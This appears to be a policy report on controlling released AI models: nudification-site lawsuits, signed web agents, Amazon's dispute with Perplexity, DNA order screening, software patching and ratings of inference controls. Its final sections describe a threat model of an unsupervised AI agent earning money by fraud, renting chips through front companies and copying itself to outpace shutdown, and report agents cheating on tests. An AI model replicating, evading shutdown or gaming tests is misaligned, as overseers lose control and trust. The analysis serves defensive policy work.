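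Courts have closed some nudification sites. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, and by mid-2025 ten had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that it accused of advertising nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind Clothoff, one of the best-known services, over a fake nude that a classmate had made of her.

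Meta's lawsuit doesn't seem to have deterred other advertisers. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram in the months after 10 September 2025 (*Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*).

Hugging Face not only stores files but also runs image tools for visitors on its own cloud service, Spaces, so it could block harmful requests there. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, in which seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3 percent of the tools that AI Forensics audited had any moderation. Gemini and ChatGPT mostly refuse such requests, so Hugging Face failed to use a control that hosts have.

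### Did fewer people use the services?

Overall traffic hasn't clearly fallen. Indicator found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Clothoff's main address had 1.98 million visits that month, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Some of Clothoff's rise could have come from visitors switching from its other addresses, but the total for the ten sites suggests that a year of removals and lawsuits had at best stopped traffic from growing.

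ISD's figures are much higher. The ten busiest sites it counted had 161 million visits in the three months to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. ISD used a broader definition that included face-swapping sites and general image editors with weak safeguards, so the two sets of figures can't show a trend. Traffic almost certainly didn't rise fivefold in the four months after October.

About 25 percent of those visits came from unpaid search results, so a search engine that hid the sites could reduce traffic noticeably. Under 4 percent came from social media, and just over half came from people who went straight to the site, perhaps from a bookmark. Search engines can't stop direct visitors, but those visitors might not find the site if it had to change its address.

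Police action against a different kind of website suggests that many would. *Booters* are services that knock other people's websites offline for a fee. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), police seized the addresses of booters, many of which soon came back under new ones. The new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the old ones. After a further round of seizures, traffic to the revived sites fell by another 70 percent but recovered within two weeks.

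Nudification sites may keep more of their customers than booters do, because many run Telegram channels where they can announce a new address. Still, the booter figures are a good reason not to treat every reappearance as a complete failure, since a site that returns with a fifth of its visitors has lost most of its business.

The evidence on fake sexual images after MrDeepfakes closed is less encouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites where people share such images. For each site, they estimated what would have happened without the shutdown, using a mix of the site's other pornography sections that had previously risen and fallen in step with its deepfake section.

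All three sites had more posts than estimated. The deepfake section of one unnamed forum averaged 737 extra posts a week, the AI section of another site had 103, and 4chan's board for sexual requests had about 3,300.

It is hard to say how much of this the shutdown caused. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images, a week earlier. Posting on the first forum had begun to pull ahead in March, before either event. 4chan had just come back from an 11-day outage.

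The increases also look too big to be explained by people moving from MrDeepfakes, which had collected about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Some of the growth probably came from better and cheaper AI tools and would have happened anyway. The study is good evidence that closing the biggest forum did not reduce sharing on the others, but it can't show whether total sharing would have been higher if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

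### A hosted model for comparison

A company that hosts its own model can still restrict it after release, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, huge numbers of X users asked Grok to undress women in photos. On 9 January xAI limited image requests to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people.

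ISD counted over 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Only about 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March. Some of that drop would have happened anyway as news coverage faded. But ISD also found that Grok appeared to have stopped making such images, and no company could have stopped every copy of Stable Diffusion from making them.

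### The EU ban

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Nobody may sell, put into service or use such a system in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As of 5 December 2026, it was far too early to measure the ban's effect.

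Under the provisional deal negotiators reached in May, the ban covers services that advertise undressing and also companies that sell a more general system without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). That could affect image editors like those on Hugging Face.

Regulators immediately turned to the companies that connect the services to their users. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says the Commission asked Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps away from users. These companies have offices and large revenues in Europe, so they are much easier to fine than an operator with a company in Belize.

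The ban's effect on the weights is less clear. The AI Act exempts some open-source software from its rules, but not from its bans. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish internet-freedom site, Alexandersson (2026) thinks the ban could cover someone who adapts an open model and offers a finished system for undressing people, but doubts that it covers distributing weights in the same way. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. However the guidelines treat download sites, someone who already has an image model at home can make these images without using any of the four services that received the Commission's questions.

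## Restricting the accounts, services and materials an AI agent needs

Some harmful uses of a model, such as generating a harmful image on a home computer, require nothing beyond the model's output. Others require the model to act in the world through tools, for example to buy laboratory supplies or break into a company's network. People other than the user control much of what those tools can access.

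### How a model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer puts it inside a program that works roughly like this:

1. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, with a set format for requesting each one.
2. The model writes a request in that format, for example to look up trains from Leeds to York on Friday.
3. The program reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
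4. The model writes its next request, perhaps to book the 9:15, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or the program stops it.

Programs of this kind are short, and many are free to download, so nobody can take them back any more than they can take back the weights. The tools vary much more:

| Tool | Where it comes from | Can anyone withhold it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Running program code | The owner's computer | No |
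| Searching stored documents | Files the owner has saved | No |
| Using a live website | The company that runs the site | Yes, at every visit |
| Email and phone accounts | The provider | Yes, by closing the account |
| Payments | A bank or card company | Yes, at every payment |
| Custom DNA | A synthesis company | Yes, at every order |
| Laboratory work | The laboratory | Yes, at every job |

With only local tools, an agent can still write software, analyse data and draft plans. It can't pay for anything or receive a parcel.

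Cyberattacks don't fit the table neatly, because nobody agrees to supply what the attacker needs. An agent that breaks into a network through a software flaw depends on the owner having left that flaw unfixed, so the owner can withhold this way in by fixing the flaw.

### Agents that identify themselves

A website can refuse certain agents only if it can recognise them. By convention, a browser or other program sends a short label, called a user-agent string, with each request to identify what kind of program it is. The site has no way to verify that the label is true.

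Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that would let websites verify which company's agent sent a request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature.

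A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), adds a card that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A site could use the card to admit one company's agent, limit another to a few requests a minute, and know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

OpenAI already signs requests from its Operator agent, Google has been experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel can check them, according to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, a personal site.

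The signature identifies whoever holds the key, but not which model the agent runs on. Someone running Kimi K3 on rented chips could create a key too. A website could then recognize that operator on later visits, but its owner would have no particular reason to trust them.

### Why labels on honest agents don't expose the others

Suppose a shop's website has 1,000 visitors in an hour. Of these, 900 are people, 80 are agents whose operators sign their requests, and 20 are agents whose operators don't. The shop can identify the 80 agents with signed requests by checking signatures. About 2 percent of the remaining 920 visitors are also agents, but the signatures don't help the shop tell which.

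If the shop refuses everyone without a signature, it stops the 20 agents but loses 900 customers. Persuading more of the honest operators to sign doesn't stop the 20 agents, because those agents were never going to sign.

Labelling can also hurt the operators who do it, since signed agents are the easiest for sites to refuse. This problem arose in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Operators are more likely to sign if sites give signed agents something in return, such as faster access.

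Websites can sometimes detect automation from other signs. Amazon, for example, identified and blocked Perplexity's assistant at one point. But such detection is guesswork, and a site that blocks too readily will also lock out people who browse in an unusual way.

### Asking people to prove they are people

A site could refuse unsigned agents without losing its human customers if those customers could prove they were human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that would let them do this. An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from that issuer. The person's phone could then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. Each website would see a different pseudonym for the same person, so two sites couldn't match their records,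 but a site that banned someone could recognise them if they returned.

The best-known working system is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It scans people's irises to make sure nobody signs up twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting this data.

A personhood credential shows that there is a person behind an account, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the person may still let an AI system operate it. The credential is therefore mainly useful for limiting the number of accounts. If a service allows one account per credential, running 10,000 accounts takes 10,000 willing people. That would seriously hinder someone trying to flood a site with fake reviews, but hardly hinder someone who needs only one account.

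Requiring a credential burdens everyone. In the shop example, 900 people would have to get one so that the shop could refuse 20 agents. Some of those people will have no identity papers or suitable phone, and an issuer's mistake could lock a person out of many services at once. These burdens may be acceptable for opening a bank account, where customers already have to identify themselves, but they are harder to justify for a small purchase such as a kettle.

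### What Amazon's lawsuit has settled so far

Amazon has also tried to keep shopping agents out through the courts. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, but Perplexity went ahead. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) of refusing to operate transparently, and Amazon sued in November.

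Amazon sued Perplexity mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district judge called the question close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store. The appeals court suspended the order and then, on 4 August, threw it out in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

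The judges based their decision on how the assistant works. The Comet browser runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They were also wary of Amazon's reading of the law because it might have made shoppers guilty of a federal crime for helping Perplexity access those computers.

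The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it did not create a new legal regime for AI agents or decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. He left open whether the answer would change if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant. He also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

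Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, the question of who accessed Amazon's computers might come up again on different facts.

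The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* says in its headline that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

So a website can exclude an agent without using the hacking law. It can block the agent with software or close the customer's account, which the agent needs to shop at Amazon. It could also use these measures against someone running a released model at home, when there may be no company like Perplexity to sue.

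The weakness of relying on sites to block AI agents is that each site decides for itself, usually for commercial reasons. Agents bypass the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages, and Amazon has its own AI shopping products. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. A shop with less reach might gladly sell to anyone's agent. Refusals driven by competition will therefore stop plenty of harmless shopping and won't necessarily protect the services a criminal would want to use.

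### How DNA companies screen their orders

A biologist can enter a DNA sequence on a supplier's website and receive the molecule by post. An AI model can help design the sequence, but someone still has to make the DNA, which gives suppliers a chance to refuse the order.

A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer, since a laboratory working on a vaccine may have a good reason to order a piece of a dangerous virus. If the software flags an order, staff can ask what it is for and refuse it if they don't get a satisfactory answer.

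Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2024 American framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but it relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

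The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026. The most useful summary is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To get certified, a supplier must:

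- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA or RNA sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, has verified
- verify who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine will have to block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This resembles the proposed AI chips that would need regular licences, except that permission also depends on what the job is.

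A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

### Who the DNA rules leave out

The policy works through federal money, so it doesn't bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive none. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

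*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays *Science* interviews with several biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was concerned about the many synthesizers already in use, because the rules apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it. Benchtop synthesizers also need chemical supplies, so governments could perhaps reach the older machines by controlling those supplies, though the summaries of the policy don't mention such a plan.

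Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the American market. Many of the affected companies want this. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for screening to be required by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). With a legal requirement, the manufacturers would no longer lose business to firms that skip the checks. Screening would also reduce one danger of the AI companies' products without restricting the products themselves.

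The European Union does not appear to have a binding rule on gene synthesis screening in force. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, noted in January that the European Commission had included such screening in a biotechnology bill. As proposed, the bill would cover suppliers whether or not their customers had public funding, which would make it broader than the American policy. It still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member governments.

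American rules could influence suppliers elsewhere in the meantime. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to the American market. Whether they do depends on how much of their business comes from federally funded laboratories.

Even advocates of screening aim for less than complete coverage. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work against biological threats, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that a would-be attacker should be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Even incomplete screening then deters attackers, because a refused order may lead to a report to the FBI.

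### Can screening recognise proteins designed by AI?

Screening software checks for similarity to known threats. AI tools can now design proteins that differ from anything in nature, so the software may not detect a dangerous one.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) tested how well four screening programs flag redesigned versions of toxins and other harmful proteins. The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, used openly available design software to produce tens of thousands of variants of 72 such proteins. The programs caught nearly all the natural versions but did much worse on some of the redesigned ones, and one program flagged only 23 percent of the variants.

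The researchers warned the makers of the programs before publishing and worked with them on an update. Afterwards the programs flagged 72 percent of the variants on average, and 97 percent of those judged most likely to work like the original protein.

The 23 percent was the worst program's result and the 72 percent was an average, so the typical improvement was smaller than those two figures suggest. The 97 percent matters more because it covers the most plausible designs, and a variant that doesn't work is harmless. About 3 percent of those designs still got through. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers had to rely on software to predict which ones would work.

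Even so, this case is encouraging for complement controls. The design tools were already public and nobody could recall them, but the makers of the screening programs could improve their software. Every supplier that installed the update was then better protected against anyone using the tools.

### Patching as a complement control

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker needs a *vulnerability*, a mistake in the software that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend. A *patch* is an update that corrects the mistake. Once the owner installs it, an attack that relied on that mistake no longer works on that computer, whichever AI model the attacker uses.

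But software is a legacy stock too. Its makers can publish a patch in a day, but thousands or millions of owners then have to install it. Suppose 100,000 servers have the same flaw, and each day owners patch a tenth of those still vulnerable. About 48,000 are vulnerable after a week, and about 4,200 after 30 days. That reduction helps a lot against an attack that spreads to every server it can find, but it doesn't protect a hospital whose server is among the remaining 4,200.

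AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

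Defenders often find recorded flaws before attackers do, so a large number of them isn't bad news in itself. Attackers have consistently exploited about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. At that rate, if the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The 1.4 percent is also based only on attacks that somebody has noticed.

Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4 percent were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be minor, recent, or fixed without the ledger showing it. Still, much of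 the world's software depends on a few volunteers, who can't read thousands of reports as fast as a model can write them.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language used on an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers audited it with the help of OpenAI and Google models and found two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

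Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners installed the fixes. TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The break-ins show that the danger was real, but it is less clear why the damage was so limited. Fast patching and the temporary restrictions probably both helped, though some break-ins could have gone unnoticed.

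The episode also shows how AI can help the defence. The people who found and reported the flaws had used the same kind of model that caused concern. PHP was fortunate to have maintainers who could respond quickly and website owners who were paying attention. An old program with no active maintainer may never get a patch, and its users would have to replace or disconnect it.

### Comparing selectivity and burden

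A control is easier to make selective if the gatekeeper can learn something about what the customer intends to do. The controls differ a good deal in this respect:

| Control | What the gatekeeper learns | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agents | Who operates the agent | Agent companies, and customers whose agents a site refuses |
| Personhood credentials | That a person is behind the account | Everyone who uses the service |
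| DNA screening | The sequence and the customer's identity | Suppliers and laboratories |
| Patching | Nothing | Software maintainers and the people who run computers |

DNA screening has an advantage over ammunition checks because a DNA sequence often shows what it could be used for. A box of cartridges looks the same whether the buyer plans to shoot targets or people, so California has to rely on checking the buyer. Most DNA orders have nothing to do with anything dangerous. Few people outside laboratories buy custom DNA, so the identity checks affect a small group whose employers can usually vouch for them.

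Screening still burdens legitimate customers. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* the new American policy would create a lot of work for biosafety officers. A university also has to make sure that none of its laboratories buys from an uncertified supplier, because one researcher's mistake could cost it money. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include keeping DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

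Patching doesn't need to be selective, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for a flaw in somebody else's server, except security testers, whose job is to get it fixed. Patching does take work, and an update can break other programs. In an emergency, people may lose access to a site for a while.

Controls on websites are the least selective. A signature identifies who is responsible for an agent, which helps a site deal with honest operators, but a shopping request from a thief with a stolen card looks much like one from the card's owner. Sites that refuse all agents burden people who use them for ordinary errands, including some who find websites hard to use because of a disability.

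These controls, unlike a chip limit aimed at one model, work without anyone knowing which model the customer has. A DNA company can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from a closed model, a released one or a textbook. But the controls have to be updated as models improve, as DNA screening software has been.

Restricting the accounts, services and materials an AI agent needs cannot prevent a harm that is complete once the model produces its output, such as a fake nude image made on a home computer.

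## Which holders of a released model these controls would stop

Whether a control works against a released model depends heavily on who has the copy. For example, an AI agent built on an open-weight model with one trillion parameters needs seven or eight H100s to run. Suppose five holders already have the weights and a runtime: a hobbyist, a company that sells access, a criminal group, a state, and a copy that keeps running with nobody in charge of it.

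Governments and companies could try three controls on them:

- *A chip limit.* Governments stop sales of new data-centre chips and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.
- *Refusal of service.* Cloud companies, download sites and payment companies turn away anyone who uses this model.
- *Tool restrictions.* Websites, banks and suppliers check what an agent or its owner asks for, and software makers patch the flaws an attacker would use.

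### How Ansari rated 20 controls on inference

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated six ways to monitor inference, seven ways to verify what a provider reports about it and seven ways to restrict it. They range from counting the tokens a customer uses to suspending an account. Each control got one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
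| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea so far | 1 |

The evidence came mainly from the technical documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026. Ansari searched these documents for keywords rather than reading them in full (Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages long). When two ratings seemed possible, Ansari chose the less optimistic one.

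Token counting has the top rating, "currently deployable", because all four companies count tokens to calculate bills. A regulator can't tell from that rating whether a company would report the numbers honestly.

To check the ratings, an engineer who had not previously been involved in the study rated seven of the 20 controls without seeing Ansari's answers. The engineer and Ansari agreed on five. For the other two, signing an agent's tool requests and monitoring a model's written reasoning, the engineer chose "near-term" and Ansari chose "currently deployable".

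Ansari summarises the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa is 0.74 if small disagreements count for less than large ones, and 0.53 if all disagreements count equally. With only seven controls, one changed answer moves the higher figure by about 0.13. The check is too small to prove much, but even if the engineer was right both times, 13 of the 20 controls would still be deployable.

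Ansari also asked whom each control would work against. This table counts the controls rated adequate against three kinds of adversary:

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of somebody else's service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer, who runs the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Someone who retrains the model | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For open-weight models, the difference between the first two rows matters most, because a user who downloads the weights becomes a deployer. Even the ratings in the second row are too optimistic for someone running a model at home, because they cover commercial providers. Ansari treats local use as a gap in their coverage.

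Ansari rated no control fully effective against a state that runs the model itself. Seventeen were rated inadequate and three partly effective: proof from secure hardware of which model is running, signed tool requests, and rate limits. Those three wouldn't do much about a released model either. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because a state would still need a commercial platform to reach customers at scale, but a state using its own copy for espionage isn't seeking customers.

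Nobody re-rated this part of the study, so the zero is one person's judgement. That judgement is fairly safe, because most of the 20 controls are features of a provider's service that a state running its own copy of the model could leave out.

The bottom row is more doubtful. Ansari rated only one control, a report on tests of the model, adequate at every level of capability. The tests should reveal that somebody has changed the model, but Ansari admits that the person could skip them or submit a different model.

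Retraining does not remove controls outside the model, however. Google, for example, runs its own check for child abuse images on pictures that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models. A host could put a similar filter in front of a released model, and the filter would still work after someone had trained the model to stop refusing.

### What each control would do to the five holders

In this table, "stops" means the holder gives up using this model for the purpose in question, and "slows" means the holder continues at greater cost or on a smaller scale. The entries are judgements based on Ansari's ratings and how the same controls have worked elsewhere.

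| Holder | Needs | Already has | Chip limit | Refusal of service | Tool restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One copy, some of the time | A home computer | Misses | Slows | Mostly miss |
| Company selling access | Many copies, a website, payments | A registered business and a bank account | Slows | Stops | Slow |
| Criminal group | A few copies, accounts, a way to collect money | Cash, false identities, helpers | Misses small operations, slows large ones | Slows | Slow, and stop some crimes |
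| State | Many copies for large operations | Data centres, laboratories, its own banks | Slows | Misses | Miss at home, slow abroad |
| Copy without an operator | A machine, money and accounts at all times | Its weights and whatever access it started with | Slows | Could stop | Slow |

#### The hobbyist

The hobbyist's graphics card cannot hold the whole model, so the easiest way to use it is through a host. Ollama, a program people normally use to run models at home, offered the larger Kimi K3 only from its own servers and only to paying subscribers, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. If Ollama dropped K3, those subscribers would immediately lose access to it.

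But refusal only slows a patient hobbyist, who could keep a compressed copy in ordinary memory, which the draft treaty doesn't count, and wait longer for answers. The hobbyist could also switch to a smaller model or use one of the networks Ansari describes, such as Petals, which split one model among many people's computers.

Tool restrictions matter only if the agent is used for tasks such as buying things, where a shop may refuse to deal with it. Most hobbyists are harmless, so slowing them down is mainly a drawback of the control.

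#### The company

Suppose eight H100s can serve 50 customers at once. A company with 1,000 customers online would then need 160 chips, ten times the draft treaty's limit. The treaty would still allow the company to run the model in a monitored facility, so the limit wouldn't shut the company down, but growth would be expensive because everyone would be competing for existing chips.

Refusal is much more serious for this company, because it can't sell anything without a website and a way to collect money, and it probably has other business that it doesn't want to lose. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies for much the same reason. The entry would be "slows" for a company set up only to sell something illegal, since many nudification sites have kept going with cryptocurrency and spare web addresses.

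Cloud platforms are especially well placed to control companies like this. Ansari judged which of the 20 controls could be a main tool for each type of authority, and counted ten for cloud platforms and marketplaces, seven for national regulators, five for countries acting together by treaty, and only one for AI companies regulating themselves. A platform that runs the model can act on every request passing through it, but several of the ten controls stop working if the platform only rents out the machines.

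Tool restrictions would make the product less useful, because websites could turn away the customers' agents.

#### The criminal group

At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, eight H100s cost $16 an hour, or about $11,700 a month. A gang that makes millions from fraud can afford that, or can buy the chips outright for around $250,000. A chip limit would hardly affect the gang unless it wanted to run hundreds of copies of the model.

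If hosts refused the group, it would have to rent through front companies or borrowed accounts and move whenever a host found out. Ansari compares identity checks at AI providers with the rules against money laundering, which require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments. Banks in more than 200 jurisdictions follow these rules, and governments coordinate them through the Financial Action Task Force, but criminals still launder money. Cloud companies have no equivalent international body, so a group refused in one country could look for a host in another.

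Tool restrictions can work against the group even when it owns its chips. The victim's bank can block a payment even if the model wrote a perfect scam email, and patching software can prevent a break-in. These measures can stop a particular crime but leave the model unchanged, and the group will then look for an easier victim.

#### The state

Export controls can limit how many chips a state has, but they can't realistically keep it below the eight H100s needed to run one copy of the model. They matter for large operations, such as running 10,000 copies, which would take about 80,000 H100s. Obtaining that many would be a noticeable burden for a country.

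States vary in their access to computing power, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A government without large data centres would depend more on foreign hosts. It could still buy its own machines to run a few copies, and it could create a convincing front company more easily than a gang could.

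A state can also supply many tools for itself, such as bank accounts, identity papers and laboratory work. But it can't order a foreign hospital not to patch its servers, so patching slows a state too, although its hackers may know of unreported flaws.

### A copy with no operator

The last and most speculative holder is an AI agent that raises its own money, gets computing power and starts more copies of itself without any person directing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, analyzed this case in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Such agents might earn money through fraud or online work, then rent or buy chips through front companies. The analysis found no decisive barrier to this once agents were capable enough, but its authors disagreed about how large the population of agents could become.

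Which holders these controls would stop depends largely on how hard it would be to buy computing power. Online fraud is difficult to prevent, but a fraudster running a large model also needs someone to provide a powerful machine. Hosts might be able to make such a machine hard to get by checking their customers. But machines with eight H100s are a standard product, and checking everyone who buys or rents one would be a lot of work.

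Refusing to supply computing power could stop a copy of the model that has no operator, while only slowing a criminal group. At $16 an hour, one copy of the example model costs about $140,000 a year to run, and the host shuts it down if it misses a payment. A criminal group that loses its host still has the weights on a disk and can start again the following week. A copy with no operator has nobody to restart it, unless another copy is running somewhere else.

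When hosts shut down one copy, others may still be running and able to pay for replacements. Suppose there are 100 copies and hosts shut down 30 a month. The total falls if the remaining copies can pay for only 20 new ones a month, but grows if they can pay for 40. So hosts don't need to find every copy at once, but they have to close hosting accounts faster than the agents can open new ones. A chip limit would help by raising the price of renting computing power, and banks could help by freezing the agents' bank accounts, though the agents might pay people to open more.

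The agents' side of this looks more plausible than it did in 2024, because released models have become more capable and some good ones now fit on a gaming graphics card. An agent could switch to one of these and no longer need a host with data-centre chips, although a weaker model would probably be worse at earning money and keeping accounts open.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR has also studied "rogue deployments" inside AI companies and found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. But an agent inside a company may have access to the company's chips, so cheating on tests there doesn't show whether a released model could keep paying to rent computing power outside.

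### Does restriction only move the use elsewhere?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make things worse. If people lose a supervised service without a replacement, some will run models on their own machines, use informal channels or turn to foreign providers with weaker rules. Hosts and regulators then see less of how people use models. Countries short of chips also become more dependent on foreign companies, since downloadable models are one of the few ways they can get advanced AI without training it themselves.

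There is evidence that people get round restrictions. Gomes points to chip smuggling and to programs that make it easy to run models at home. The paper also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned.

This evidence doesn't show how much use shifts elsewhere, or whether total use stays the same. The survey gives no figure for how many employees obeyed the ban. Many people run models at home because it is cheap or private, and would do so even if there were no restrictions. Smuggling proves that some people evade a control, but people also evade California's ammunition checks, and that alone doesn't tell us whether the checks reduce shootings.

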